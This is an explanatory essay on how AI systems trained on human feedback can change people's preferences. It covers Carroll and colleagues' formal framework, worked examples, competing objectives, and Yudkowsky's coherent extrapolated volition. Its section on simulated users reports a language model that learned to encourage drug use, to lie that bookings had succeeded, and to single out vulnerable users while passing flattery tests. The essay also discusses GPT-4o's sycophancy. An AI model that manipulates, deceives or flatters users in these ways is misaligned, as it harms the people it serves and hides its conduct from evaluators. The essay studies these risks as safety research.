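### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how actions change the state, and a reward function R. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

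⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The new part, Θ, is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can give an event a high score in one state and a low score in another. The transition rule T(s_(t+1), θ_(t+1) | s_t, θ_t, a_t) gives the probability of the next states of the world and the person, given their current states and the AI's action. The AI can therefore change the person as well as the world.

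In this framework, R_θ is the reward function that a good reward-learning method would produce if applied to a person in state θ. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single "true" reward function underlies the reward functions learned in different states. Even if one does, they argue, developers could recover it only by knowing exactly how a person's feedback departs from it, or by questioning the person in an ideal state of mind that nobody reaches.

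To train a system, developers need one total for each possible course of events, and so must choose whose scores to add up. Write r(θ, t) for the score that the person in state θ gives to what happens at step t. Over H steps, from t = 0 to t = H − 1, three of the options are:

real-time reward = Σ r(θ_t, t)

initial reward = Σ r(θ_0, t)

final reward = Σ r(θ_H, t)

Real-time reward takes the person's view at each moment, initial reward takes the view they started with, and final reward takes the view they end up with. If preferences never change, all three give the same total, which is why the question does not come up in ordinary RLHF. (Carroll and colleagues compare five more options, which mostly try to limit or avoid the AI's influence.)

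### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural, sceptical state. Bob's scores depend on his state:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical Bob | +10 | −100 |
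| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts out sceptical and the developers use real-time reward. The first dose of conspiracy content scores −100 because Bob is still sceptical when he rates it, and each later dose scores 100 because he has become a conspiracy theorist. Over H steps, always showing the content gives a total reward of −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing it gives 10H. The totals are −100 and 10 after one step, 0 and 20 after two, and 100 and 30 after three, so over three or more steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

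With final reward, the system is rewarded for influencing Bob from the first step. If it shows him the content once, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and, looking back, gives it +100. Final reward does not count the objection he would have made as a sceptic.

Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, because every dose then costs 100. But if the developers happen to take their reading when he is already a conspiracy theorist, every dose earns 100 for as long as the system runs. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If Bob somehow came back to his senses, the system would show him conspiracy theories until he lost them again, since his new objections would not count. These are the totals over three steps:

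| Scoring rule | Never show the content | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, Bob starts sceptical | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward, Bob starts sceptical | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts sceptical | 30 | −300 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |

Adding up real-time reward makes sense only if the points of two very different Bobs measure the same thing and can meaningfully be added. On that assumption, a defender of real-time reward could reply that, if the numbers are right, the influence is good for Bob because he enjoys the content more than he disliked the first dose. Carroll and colleagues point out that a sceptical Bob who knew about the rule could protect himself by changing his objection from −100 to a more negative number, and that the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own score in turn, without end.

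They also give an example in which maximizing real-time reward goes against what every version of the person prefers. In her usual state, a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In her influenced state, she gives 25 points to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both versions prefer being left alone by 5 points, but the influenced version gives each option 20 more points, so the policy with the highest total reward is to influence her at every step except the last. Over two steps, influencing her and then leaving her alone yields 25 points, while leaving her alone twice yields 10. The rule gives the AI a reason to turn her into someone who gives higher scores, even though no version of her asked for that. This seems a stronger objection than Bob's case because it does not require us to decide which version of the person to trust.

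### Which scoring rule do existing methods use?

Developers rarely choose between these rules deliberately. According to Carroll and colleagues, the choice follows from when people give feedback. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, which amounts to real-time reward. In RLHF, annotators judge a response after reading all of it, so the text can change their minds before they score it, as with final reward. Flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving out awkward facts can all raise the score this way.

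Developers optimize for initial reward when they first learn a reward model and then train a system against it over many turns of simulated conversation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers record his preferences. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them.

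These matches depend on strong simplifications, including that the system can tell which cognitive state a person is in and that people in the same state change in the same way. Without these assumptions, a reward model is a mixture of many people's scores in many states. The RLHF match also requires treating each word of a response as a separate step. If a whole response is a single step, the method looks more like optimising for the current moment alone. Carroll and colleagues offer the matches as rough interpretations, which are not a sound basis for predicting a particular product's behaviour.

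An AI system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them away from new experiences. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The player initially cares only about delivering finished dishes, but anyone who puts an onion in a pot comes to enjoy that job more. A robot that scores everything by the player's initial preferences has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when adding one would help the team, because a player who discovers a taste for onions will deliver fewer dishes. With real-time reward, which scores each moment by the player's preferences at that moment, the robot might block the plates instead, because a soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who loves onions has more to enjoy.

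### Derek the poet

A system that serves only a person's initial preferences can still have an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate the life.

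An assistant that scores everything by Derek's initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. The original Derek wanted a poet's life most, but living it changes what he wants, although the assistant gains nothing from the change itself. The new Derek rates his situation −10 at every step, and the assistant ignores that rating. Carroll and colleagues show that such examples can make the person's later unhappiness arbitrarily severe.

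Their definition of an influence incentive covers this case because it requires only that every best policy change how the person's preferences develop, compared with the AI doing nothing. Some earlier definitions count only cases where the system gains from the change itself. Derek's assistant has no incentive to influence him under those definitions, even though it changes his preferences.

It is less clear whether the assistant wrongs Derek than whether it wrongs Bob. Derek said in advance that he would accept unhappiness for the sake of poetry, and people often want help sticking to a hard plan. But he accepted being an unhappy poet who still wanted to write. He ends up losing that ambition, and his earlier acceptance does not obviously cover this change.

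In another of their examples, an assistant changes what a person wants in order to fulfil the person's original wish. The person drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one unit less than their target. The assistant can best fulfil this wish by making the person anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. The person then drinks two units, as they originally wanted, but is unhappier than before because they are now worried and still missing their target.

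### Training on simulated users

All of these examples are calculations on paper. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with real language models. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. After each conversation, the simulated user gave something like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising.

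They generated 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Others asked for help with a booking that would fail because of a technical error, wanted advice on whether to try something risky for the first time, or asked political questions that revealed their opinions. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

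Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. The booking assistant told people that their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users were unsure about a risky action, the model left out the drawbacks, which made those users much more likely to go ahead. It also agreed with even the most extreme political views. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

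In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of such users. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model identified them from background information in the conversation and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After this training, the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity matched the original model's, so a developer who relied on these tests would have missed the problem.

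The attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but did little to fix its behavior, even at up to three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and instead subtly discourage users from making one, which is harder to detect.

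This is limited evidence about changing values. Most of the simulated users wanted the harmful response from the start, so the model gained by finding an existing weakness and did not need to create one. The advice task comes closest to Bob's case, because the model influenced what the user did and the user's good experience afterwards raised the rating. But the researchers had written the simulation so that harmful choices felt good, and they call that set-up unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts more influence, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly.

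The results also apply more directly to feedback from users than to ratings by paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Pooling anonymous ratings has the fault of erasing differences in people's values, but it also makes it harder for a model to target anyone.

### What happened with real users

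On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. This fits what Williams and colleagues had predicted, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode cannot show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

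OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret what the model encouraged. It would not help in a case like Bob's, where the person ends up content and the influence is worthwhile only over the longer term.

*Who's in Charge?* found in 2026 that users gave higher ratings to potentially harmful conversations with Claude. This supports the assumption in Williams and colleagues' experiment that was easiest to doubt in 2024, that some real people reward responses that are bad for them. Severe cases were much rarer among those conversations than vulnerable users were in the experiment, but the targeting of vulnerable users showed little sign of fading when the researchers made that group even smaller. No one has yet tested whether a model trained repeatedly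 on real users' ratings also changes what those users value.

### In defence of a fixed target

The best argument for treating preferences as static is that it works. A single reward model gives developers something definite to optimise, and RLHF has produced models that many people find useful. The DR-MDP framework, which allows preferences to change, is hard to apply to real people because developers would have to learn every reward function a person might come to have and how the AI's actions lead from one to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest pooling data from many people in different states of mind, on the assumption that people in the same state change in the same way.

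Carroll and colleagues also prove a result that partly supports the defence. Once developers have decided how to score each possible course of events, they can express that decision as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function, provided that the "state" includes the whole history of the world and the person. A fixed reward function can therefore take account of changes in preferences. In current practice, however, nobody decides how to score them, and the timing of the feedback determines the scoring by accident. This may do little harm for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who otherwise criticise reward learning, accept it where the task is narrow and people are willing to trade off their values against one another.

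Developers can also keep collecting preferences and retraining the reward model, which makes the reward signal dynamic, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a faster method, in which a model infers a person's current reward function from a few example choices, without retraining. Choices alone don't determine the reward function, but the paper proves that adding response times can. Either method would fix the problem with pooling Alice's ratings from January and June.

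Neither would fix Bob's problem. If the developers question him again after he has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will record the result of the influence as his preference. Fresh data did not prevent manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment either. The researchers updated the model on new feedback in every round, and the model learned to manipulate from that feedback.

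Retraining can give a recommender an incentive to change its viewers that it did not have before. Carroll and colleagues consider a video recommender that always picks the video it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. It does not plan beyond the current pick. But each round of retraining improves its predictions with data on what viewers did after the previous version's picks, and alternating between picking by prediction and improving the predictions is a standard way to solve long-term planning problems. If the predictions were accurate enough, the recommender would eventually choose as though it had planned the whole session, including any change in the viewer that makes the session longer. Real predictions are less accurate and real audiences keep changing, so it is unclear how strong this effect is in practice.

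Finally, a defender can argue that many preferences hardly change while a model is in use. If developers replace a model every year, its reward model only has to stay accurate for about a year. People's general values are fairly stable over a decade, and some of the standards annotators apply, such as whether a program runs or a summary matches the original text, are even more stable. The argument is weaker for moral judgements and personal advice, where people reverse some of their answers within days.

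The evidence of stability also comes mostly from people whom no one was trying to change, whereas a system that optimises for ratings may change users' preferences wherever that raises its score. How much this matters depends on what the system can gain. A companion app that learns from its users' ratings has far more room to raise its score by changing what they want from company than a coding assistant, which can do little to change a user's view of whether a program works.

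## Objectives that allow for changing preferences

A developer who stops assuming that preferences are static can correct preference learning in two ways. They can have the system keep measuring what people want and adjust as they change, or they can rewrite the objective so that the system gains nothing by changing people. The first method alone would not help Bob, because the AI itself turned him into a conspiracy theorist and would then adjust to his new preferences.

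### Keeping up with a person who changes

A tracker gives recent evidence more weight than old evidence. The updating rule of Tomašev and colleagues does this by closing a fixed fraction λ of the gap between the assistant's estimate and the latest reading. If a learner instead averages all its data equally and has seen 100 choices made under a person's old preferences, ten choices under new ones move its estimate only 9% of the way towards the new preferences. With λ = 0.1, the same ten choices move it 65% of the way. However, the λ = 0.1 estimate is never steadier than an average of about 19 readings, however many the learner has seen. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses this kind of tracking for a system that infers a reward function by watching others pursue it. The system's constant step size corresponds to λ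 and lets it follow a reward that jumps at times it cannot predict.

Weighting recent data does little good if the system shows people only what it already expects them to want, because it then collects little evidence about the alternatives. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises reviews for each user and learns from feedback which aspects the user cares about. One simulation tested two versions of the system on a user whose interest moved steadily from one aspect to another. Both lagged behind the change, since feedback arrives only after each summary. The version that picked its material partly at random gradually shifted to the new aspect, while the other recovered less well.

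*PEARL* (2026) reports a similar benefit from exploring. Three quarters of its simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds of training, then kept the new ones. Every method lost reward during the reversal, but the one that explored more in those rounds finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose the option that looked best. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) notes that a fixed reward scorer may fail once preferences shift, but that continually updating it can make it unstable.

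In all this work, the researchers scripted or assumed a change in preferences that would have happened whatever the system did. Such tests cannot distinguish a system that follows changes in people's preferences from one that causes them.

Suppose a tracker with λ = 0.5 starts with accurate estimates of Bob's preferences. He is still a sceptic, and he scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. While exploring, the tracker shows him one conspiracy theory, which converts him. He now scores conspiracy theories at +100 and being left alone at −100. After one update, the tracker's estimates are 0 and −45, so it shows him more conspiracy theories. It would have made the same updates if Bob had reached his new opinions through a year of independent reading, because the rule takes no account of how he came to want something. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in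 Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem as a feedback loop between the system and the model that evaluates it.

### What would have happened anyway

To shield people, a developer has to know which changes the AI caused. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the AI takes a "do nothing" action at every step. The inaction baseline is the set of sequences of cognitive states a person could pass through under the inaction policy, with the probability of each. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, for better or worse.

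Doing nothing is easy to define for an assistant that waits for requests, but harder to define for a social media feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. The choice matters because a shift in a user's politics may count as influence when compared with having no platform, but not when compared with a reverse chronological feed.

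One way to use the baseline is to let it supply the judge:

natural-shifts reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score given by the preferences the person would have had at that step without the AI

Scoring the AI by the preferences a person would have had without it avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause. If Charlie would have come to question his unhealthy patterns of thought on his own, the therapy chatbot has to serve the preferences he would have had then. Bob is safe too, since he would have remained a sceptic. But the objective fails Derek. He would have gone on wanting to be a poet without the assistant, so the assistant is scored by that ambition at every step and pushes him into a life he hates. The objective also gives the AI no credit for helping people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

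A stricter objective forbids influence altogether:

constrained real-time reward = the highest real-time reward available to a policy that leaves the course of the person's preferences exactly as it would have been without the AI

Requiring an AI to leave people's preferences on their natural course would stop it from pushing Derek into poetry, because that would change him. But the constraint would also rule out most useful help, which changes people too. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only option it allows is to do nothing. A therapist under the same constraint could not treat clients, because treatment would alter the natural course of their state of mind.

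### How far ahead the system plans

A developer might instead stop the system from planning ahead. With a myopic objective, the system picks the action that scores best at the current step by the person's current preferences, and ignores everything later. This protects Bob while he is a sceptic, because converting him brings gains only later.

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why long horizons are dangerous under real-time reward. In the theorem, a person has two possible sets of preferences, the world is finite and fully predictable, and some action permanently replaces the first set with the second. If some policy earns a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, then every optimal policy makes the change, provided the system plans far enough ahead. The system loses reward once to make the change but gains the advantage at every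 later step. If changing someone loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

However, the advantage has to last. In another example from the paper, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point fewer in each step after that. Influence is therefore the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

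Short horizons are also unsafe, as their clickbait example shows. A misleading headline gets a better immediate response than real news, but it leaves the viewer disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose a trusting viewer gives news 10 points and clickbait 15, while a disillusioned viewer gives news 4 and clickbait 0. A system that plans one step ahead picks clickbait, gets 15 points, and then gets at most 4 per step. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because news followed by clickbait is worth 25 points and clickbait followed by news is worth 19. If it makes a new two-step plan after every choice, it keeps choosing news.

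Changing a recommender's planning horizon to remove one kind of influence on users may introduce another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a recommender that plans further ahead may also discover how to make its users addicted, which a system with a shorter horizon would have no chance to learn.

Natural-shifts reward also fails in the clickbait case. If the baseline is a feed of real news, the viewer would have stayed trusting, and a trusting viewer gives clickbait 15 points every time. The system therefore keeps serving clickbait to a viewer who now gives it 0.

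### Choosing one version in advance

The next objective avoids the baseline by naming a single authority:

privileged reward = the sum, over all steps, of the score given by one set of preferences that the developer has chosen as the correct one

Coherent extrapolated volition allows for changing preferences by deferring to what people would want under better conditions. It permits any influence on people that the chosen idealized version of them would approve of, so which influences are allowed depends on which version is chosen.

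Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice cannot be made mathematically, using an example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with Bob as he was before the AI acted, but with Diana as she is afterwards. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if those intuitions are right, it gets one of them wrong. Even a sensible choice of which preferences to privilege can lead the AI to turn the person into someone else, as it does if the developer privileges Derek's ambition.

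### Change that every version prefers

Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that does not require anyone to pick a version. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if, for every version of the person that could come about,

total score of the policy ≥ total score of doing nothing

Both totals come from the same version's scores. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another.

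A tutoring assistant can pass this test while changing what its pupil cares about. Mina is bored by mathematics but wants to pass her exam. The assistant can leave her alone or teach her through puzzles, and the puzzles will make her enjoy the subject. These are her scores for each lesson:

| | No lesson | Puzzle lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Mina now, bored by mathematics | 0 | +4 |
| Mina later, enjoying mathematics | −2 | +10 |

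Over three lessons, the bored Mina gives the puzzles 12 points and inaction 0, while the later Mina, who enjoys mathematics, gives the puzzles 30 and inaction −6. Both prefer the puzzles, so the influence passes the test. Multiplying all the later Mina's scores by a hundred wouldn't change the result, because the test never compares one version's scores with the other's.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes. Over three steps, the sceptical Bob gives inaction 30 points. Each conspiracy theory replaces a +10 with a −100, so even one lowers his total to −80, no matter how much the conspiracy-theorist Bob would enjoy it.

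The objectives lead to different behaviour in the five cases:

| Objective | Bob, a sceptic | Derek | Trusting viewer | Diana, tired | Mina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Teach |
| No influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| One step at a time | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Teach |
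| Privileged: original version | Leave alone | Push into poetry | Clickbait | Leave alone | Teach |
| Privileged: changed version | Show conspiracy theories | Leave alone | News | Nudge | Teach |
| Unambiguously desirable | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Teach |

Only the last objective protects Bob, Derek and the viewer while still allowing Mina to be taught. Its weakness in these cases is that Diana stays on the couch, because it gives her tired self a veto.

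Even versions of a person that nobody intends to create have that veto. Suppose the assistant could also teach so badly that Mina came to hate mathematics, and that she would then rate a puzzle lesson −20 and no lesson 0. The puzzle lesson would fail the test, even though it would never make her hate mathematics.

The test can also be too lenient. In the example of the person who wants to drink more water, the test allows the assistant to make them anxious about dehydration. Every version of the person, including the anxious ones, would rather drink two units than one. Anxiety is unpleasant, but an anxious version counts that unpleasantness on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out.

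The test also has a problem when several changes pass it. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can persuade Taylor to do either. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst, so both changes pass. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would be glad of it afterwards. The test leaves the choice to an arbitrary tie-break, so the AI decides which one Taylor becomes.

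The idea of asking both earlier and later selves also appears in the debate about when governments may steer people's choices. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) considers a rule that a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it both before and after being nudged, and argues that even this approval does not guarantee that the nudge is legitimate.

### Penalising a recommender for shifting its users

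Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested an early form of shielding in simulation. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. Users whose preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove users towards a single direction, and a myopic one did so to a lesser degree.

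The researchers then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores: engagement by users' current preferences, by their starting preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The last of these was a stand-in for having no recommender. Averages per simulated user were as follows:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
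|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. With it, the items suited them by all three standards. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably not accept it voluntarily. The other two scores improved, but the recommender was trained on them, so the improvement shows that the penalty works as designed but not whether users are better off.

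A real company would not know how its users' preferences change, so the team also trained a model to predict this from users' past choices. The model ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the one without a penalty, predicting a score by natural preferences of 2.05 when the true score was −1.09. A company that relied on the prediction would have mistaken harm for a modest benefit. The simulation was also designed to reward manipulation, and the method requires a good model of how people choose among the items they see.

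The 2024 analysis by Carroll and colleagues partly undercuts this earlier work. It treats the natural-shifts idea as one of eight objectives, and Derek's case shows that this objective can itself reward harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues left tests with real human data to future work and considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

### Past, present and future selves

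Philosophers have studied the same conflict within a single life. Derek Parfit discussed a "present-aim theory", close to initial reward, on which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to those they will have later. Krister Bykvist argues that people should also consider who they might become and how each of those possible selves would judge the life they were leading. Carroll and colleagues object that this means trusting the judgement of future selves, which is risky if an AI may have shaped them.

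*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives examples that raise problems for either view. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. On the same day, she receives an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics. Her years of wanting to play seem to give her little reason to join the band, which suggests that abandoned desires no longer carry much weight. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise until the book no longer meets them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Deferring to her future preferences would therefore count against whichever option she picks.

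Pettigrew's answer is that a person should decide as a group of selves would, by averaging:

value of an outcome = w₁ × past self's score + w₂ × present self's score + w₃ × future self's score

The weights add up to 1, and the scores have to be on a common scale. The person then uses their present beliefs to work out how likely each option is to lead to each outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value.

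One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer. Conservation suits her present values better, but police work would teach her to value conformity, and she would then find it slightly more satisfying than she would have found conservation. Suppose she gives conservation 7 points now and would still give it 7 as a police officer, but her score for police work would rise from 4 to 8. If we ignore her past values, police work scores higher overall only when her future values get more than three quarters of the weight.

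Pettigrew wrote about people who choose for themselves, but an AI that can decide which future self exists could exploit the formula. If Aneri's present self has a weight of 0.8 and her future self 0.2, police work scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, well below the alternative's 7. But if an assistant could make her so devoted to conformity that she would give police work 20 points, its score would rise to 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 7.2, and police work would win. The weights and her present opinion of the job would be the same, but the average would now include a more enthusiastic future self that the assistant had created.

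Who sets the weights therefore matters, and none of the obvious answers is neutral. If the present self sets them, a Bob who is already a conspiracy theorist can give himself all the weight and lock in his views. Carroll and colleagues warn that if a person resets the weights at every decision, that person's plans may become inconsistent. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, an assistant gains by changing the person early. A developer could exclude every self that exists only because of the AI, but this would rule out both the Mina who enjoys mathematics and the Bob who believes in conspiracies. Excluding only selves produced by improper influence would be better, but it requires a criterion for improper influence.

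It is also unclear whether weights and scores can be separated. Carroll and colleagues point out that the sceptical Bob's scores may already reflect how much he wants his happiness as a future conspiracy theorist to count, in which case weighting that future self separately would count the same opinion twice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences cannot be the target for AI assistants with a broad role, because preferences change and depend on context. They would instead align an assistant with standards for what a good assistant does, which the people it affects would agree on. Such a standard could allow a tutor to make mathematics enjoyable and forbid it to make pupils anxious, without adding up the scores of a pupil's different selves. People would still have to decide when to revise the standard, and by then the assistant might have influenced their views about what a good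 tutor does.

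## Extrapolation to what people would come to value

If an AI system has already influenced what people want, their current opinions are a poor guide to how it should behave. One response is to have the AI work out what people would value under better conditions, such as with more knowledge or more time to think, and act on that. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. CEV is a kind of privileged reward in which the authority is an idealised version of humanity.

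### Fred's decision and Fred's volition

Yudkowsky starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but wouldn't really help him. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

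This case is easy because Fred needs to learn only one fact to choose correctly. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligence to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and would give up many of his people's beliefs along the way. Today's Fred might not recognise the person he would become. Still, some of his present wishes already apply, since he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

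To extrapolate, the AI would model people's minds, make changes such as adding knowledge or a year of thought, and predict the opinions that result. The definition of CEV lists the changes and the conditions for acting on them:

| Clause | Yudkowsky's example or explanation |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Fred asks for box B once he knows where the diamond is |
| "thought faster" | Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would prefer a plan with three ropes and a teddy bear |
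| "were more the people we wished we were" | Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the killing is not part of his volition |
| "had grown up farther together" | The AI models people who influence one another, not someone who makes every decision alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make, the AI leaves the options open |
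| "cohere rather than interfere" | A strong, clear preference of 10% of people may outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60% |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | The AI leaves out any desire that Fred would not want it to count |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself |

### How much the AI may do with an uncertain answer

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. "Spread" is high when a person's volition has several possible outcomes, as when there is a 30% chance that they will want a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long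 education first, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

The AI needs strong agreement among extrapolated people before it steers humanity towards a particular future, but much less before it prevents something. This is because wrongly preventing something removes only one option, while steering humanity towards the wrong future can remove all the others. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

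When the extrapolation leads to different answers, the AI does not act on the most likely one. If it estimated a 55% chance that humanity would eventually abolish private property, abolishing it now would pre-empt a decision people have not made. If people's volitions prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should suspend itself or shut down, so that the failure is visible and safe.

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic" because it is mainly meant to find out what humanity would want to replace it with. That could be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI. For the same reason, he starts from a collective volition instead of giving each person an AI that follows their own. A collective process could later hand control to individuals, but separate individual processes could not redesign the rules that connect them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

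Two days after drafting the plan, Yudkowsky revised it, and he left the revision in the paper. He decided that he had confused a procedure for choosing a successor with a description of a pleasant world. He now thought the rules about steering and preventing belonged mainly in the description, because an initial procedure that demands compromise makes it hard to escape the programmers' early mistakes. If people agreed strongly enough, the procedure itself might need to be rewritten outright. The revision makes the caution about steering less reassuring, since that caution might not apply when the AI makes its largest decision.

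A later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, is more cautious about when to use CEV. It recommends that developers first build an AI for limited tasks and consider CEV for their second AI. Even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on value judgements, so developers are unlikely to get all of CEV right on their first attempt.

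### What stays fixed

Under CEV, everything a person values today may change. The proposal holds fixed the rule by which those values would properly change, and it assumes that an AI can read this rule from people as they are now. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* states the assumption precisely. For a given person at a given moment, what is right is a "logical constant", meaning a definite answer that is already settled although nobody has computed it:

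what is right for person p at time t = E(the mind of p at time t)

Here E is the extrapolation. People can be wrong about the answer, but they cannot alter it by changing their opinion, just as they cannot alter the number of grains of sand on a beach that way. If a pill made Alice want to kill people, she would start to act on a different standard, but killing would not become right by the standard she has now.

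The extrapolation has to exclude some influences that would change a person's mind. Arbital gives the example of patterns of rotating pixels that might "hack" a human brain, and says the extrapolation should use conditions the person would endorse to distinguish these from valid arguments. So the extrapolation needs both a starting set of values and a way to tell improvement from corruption, and the present person must supply both.

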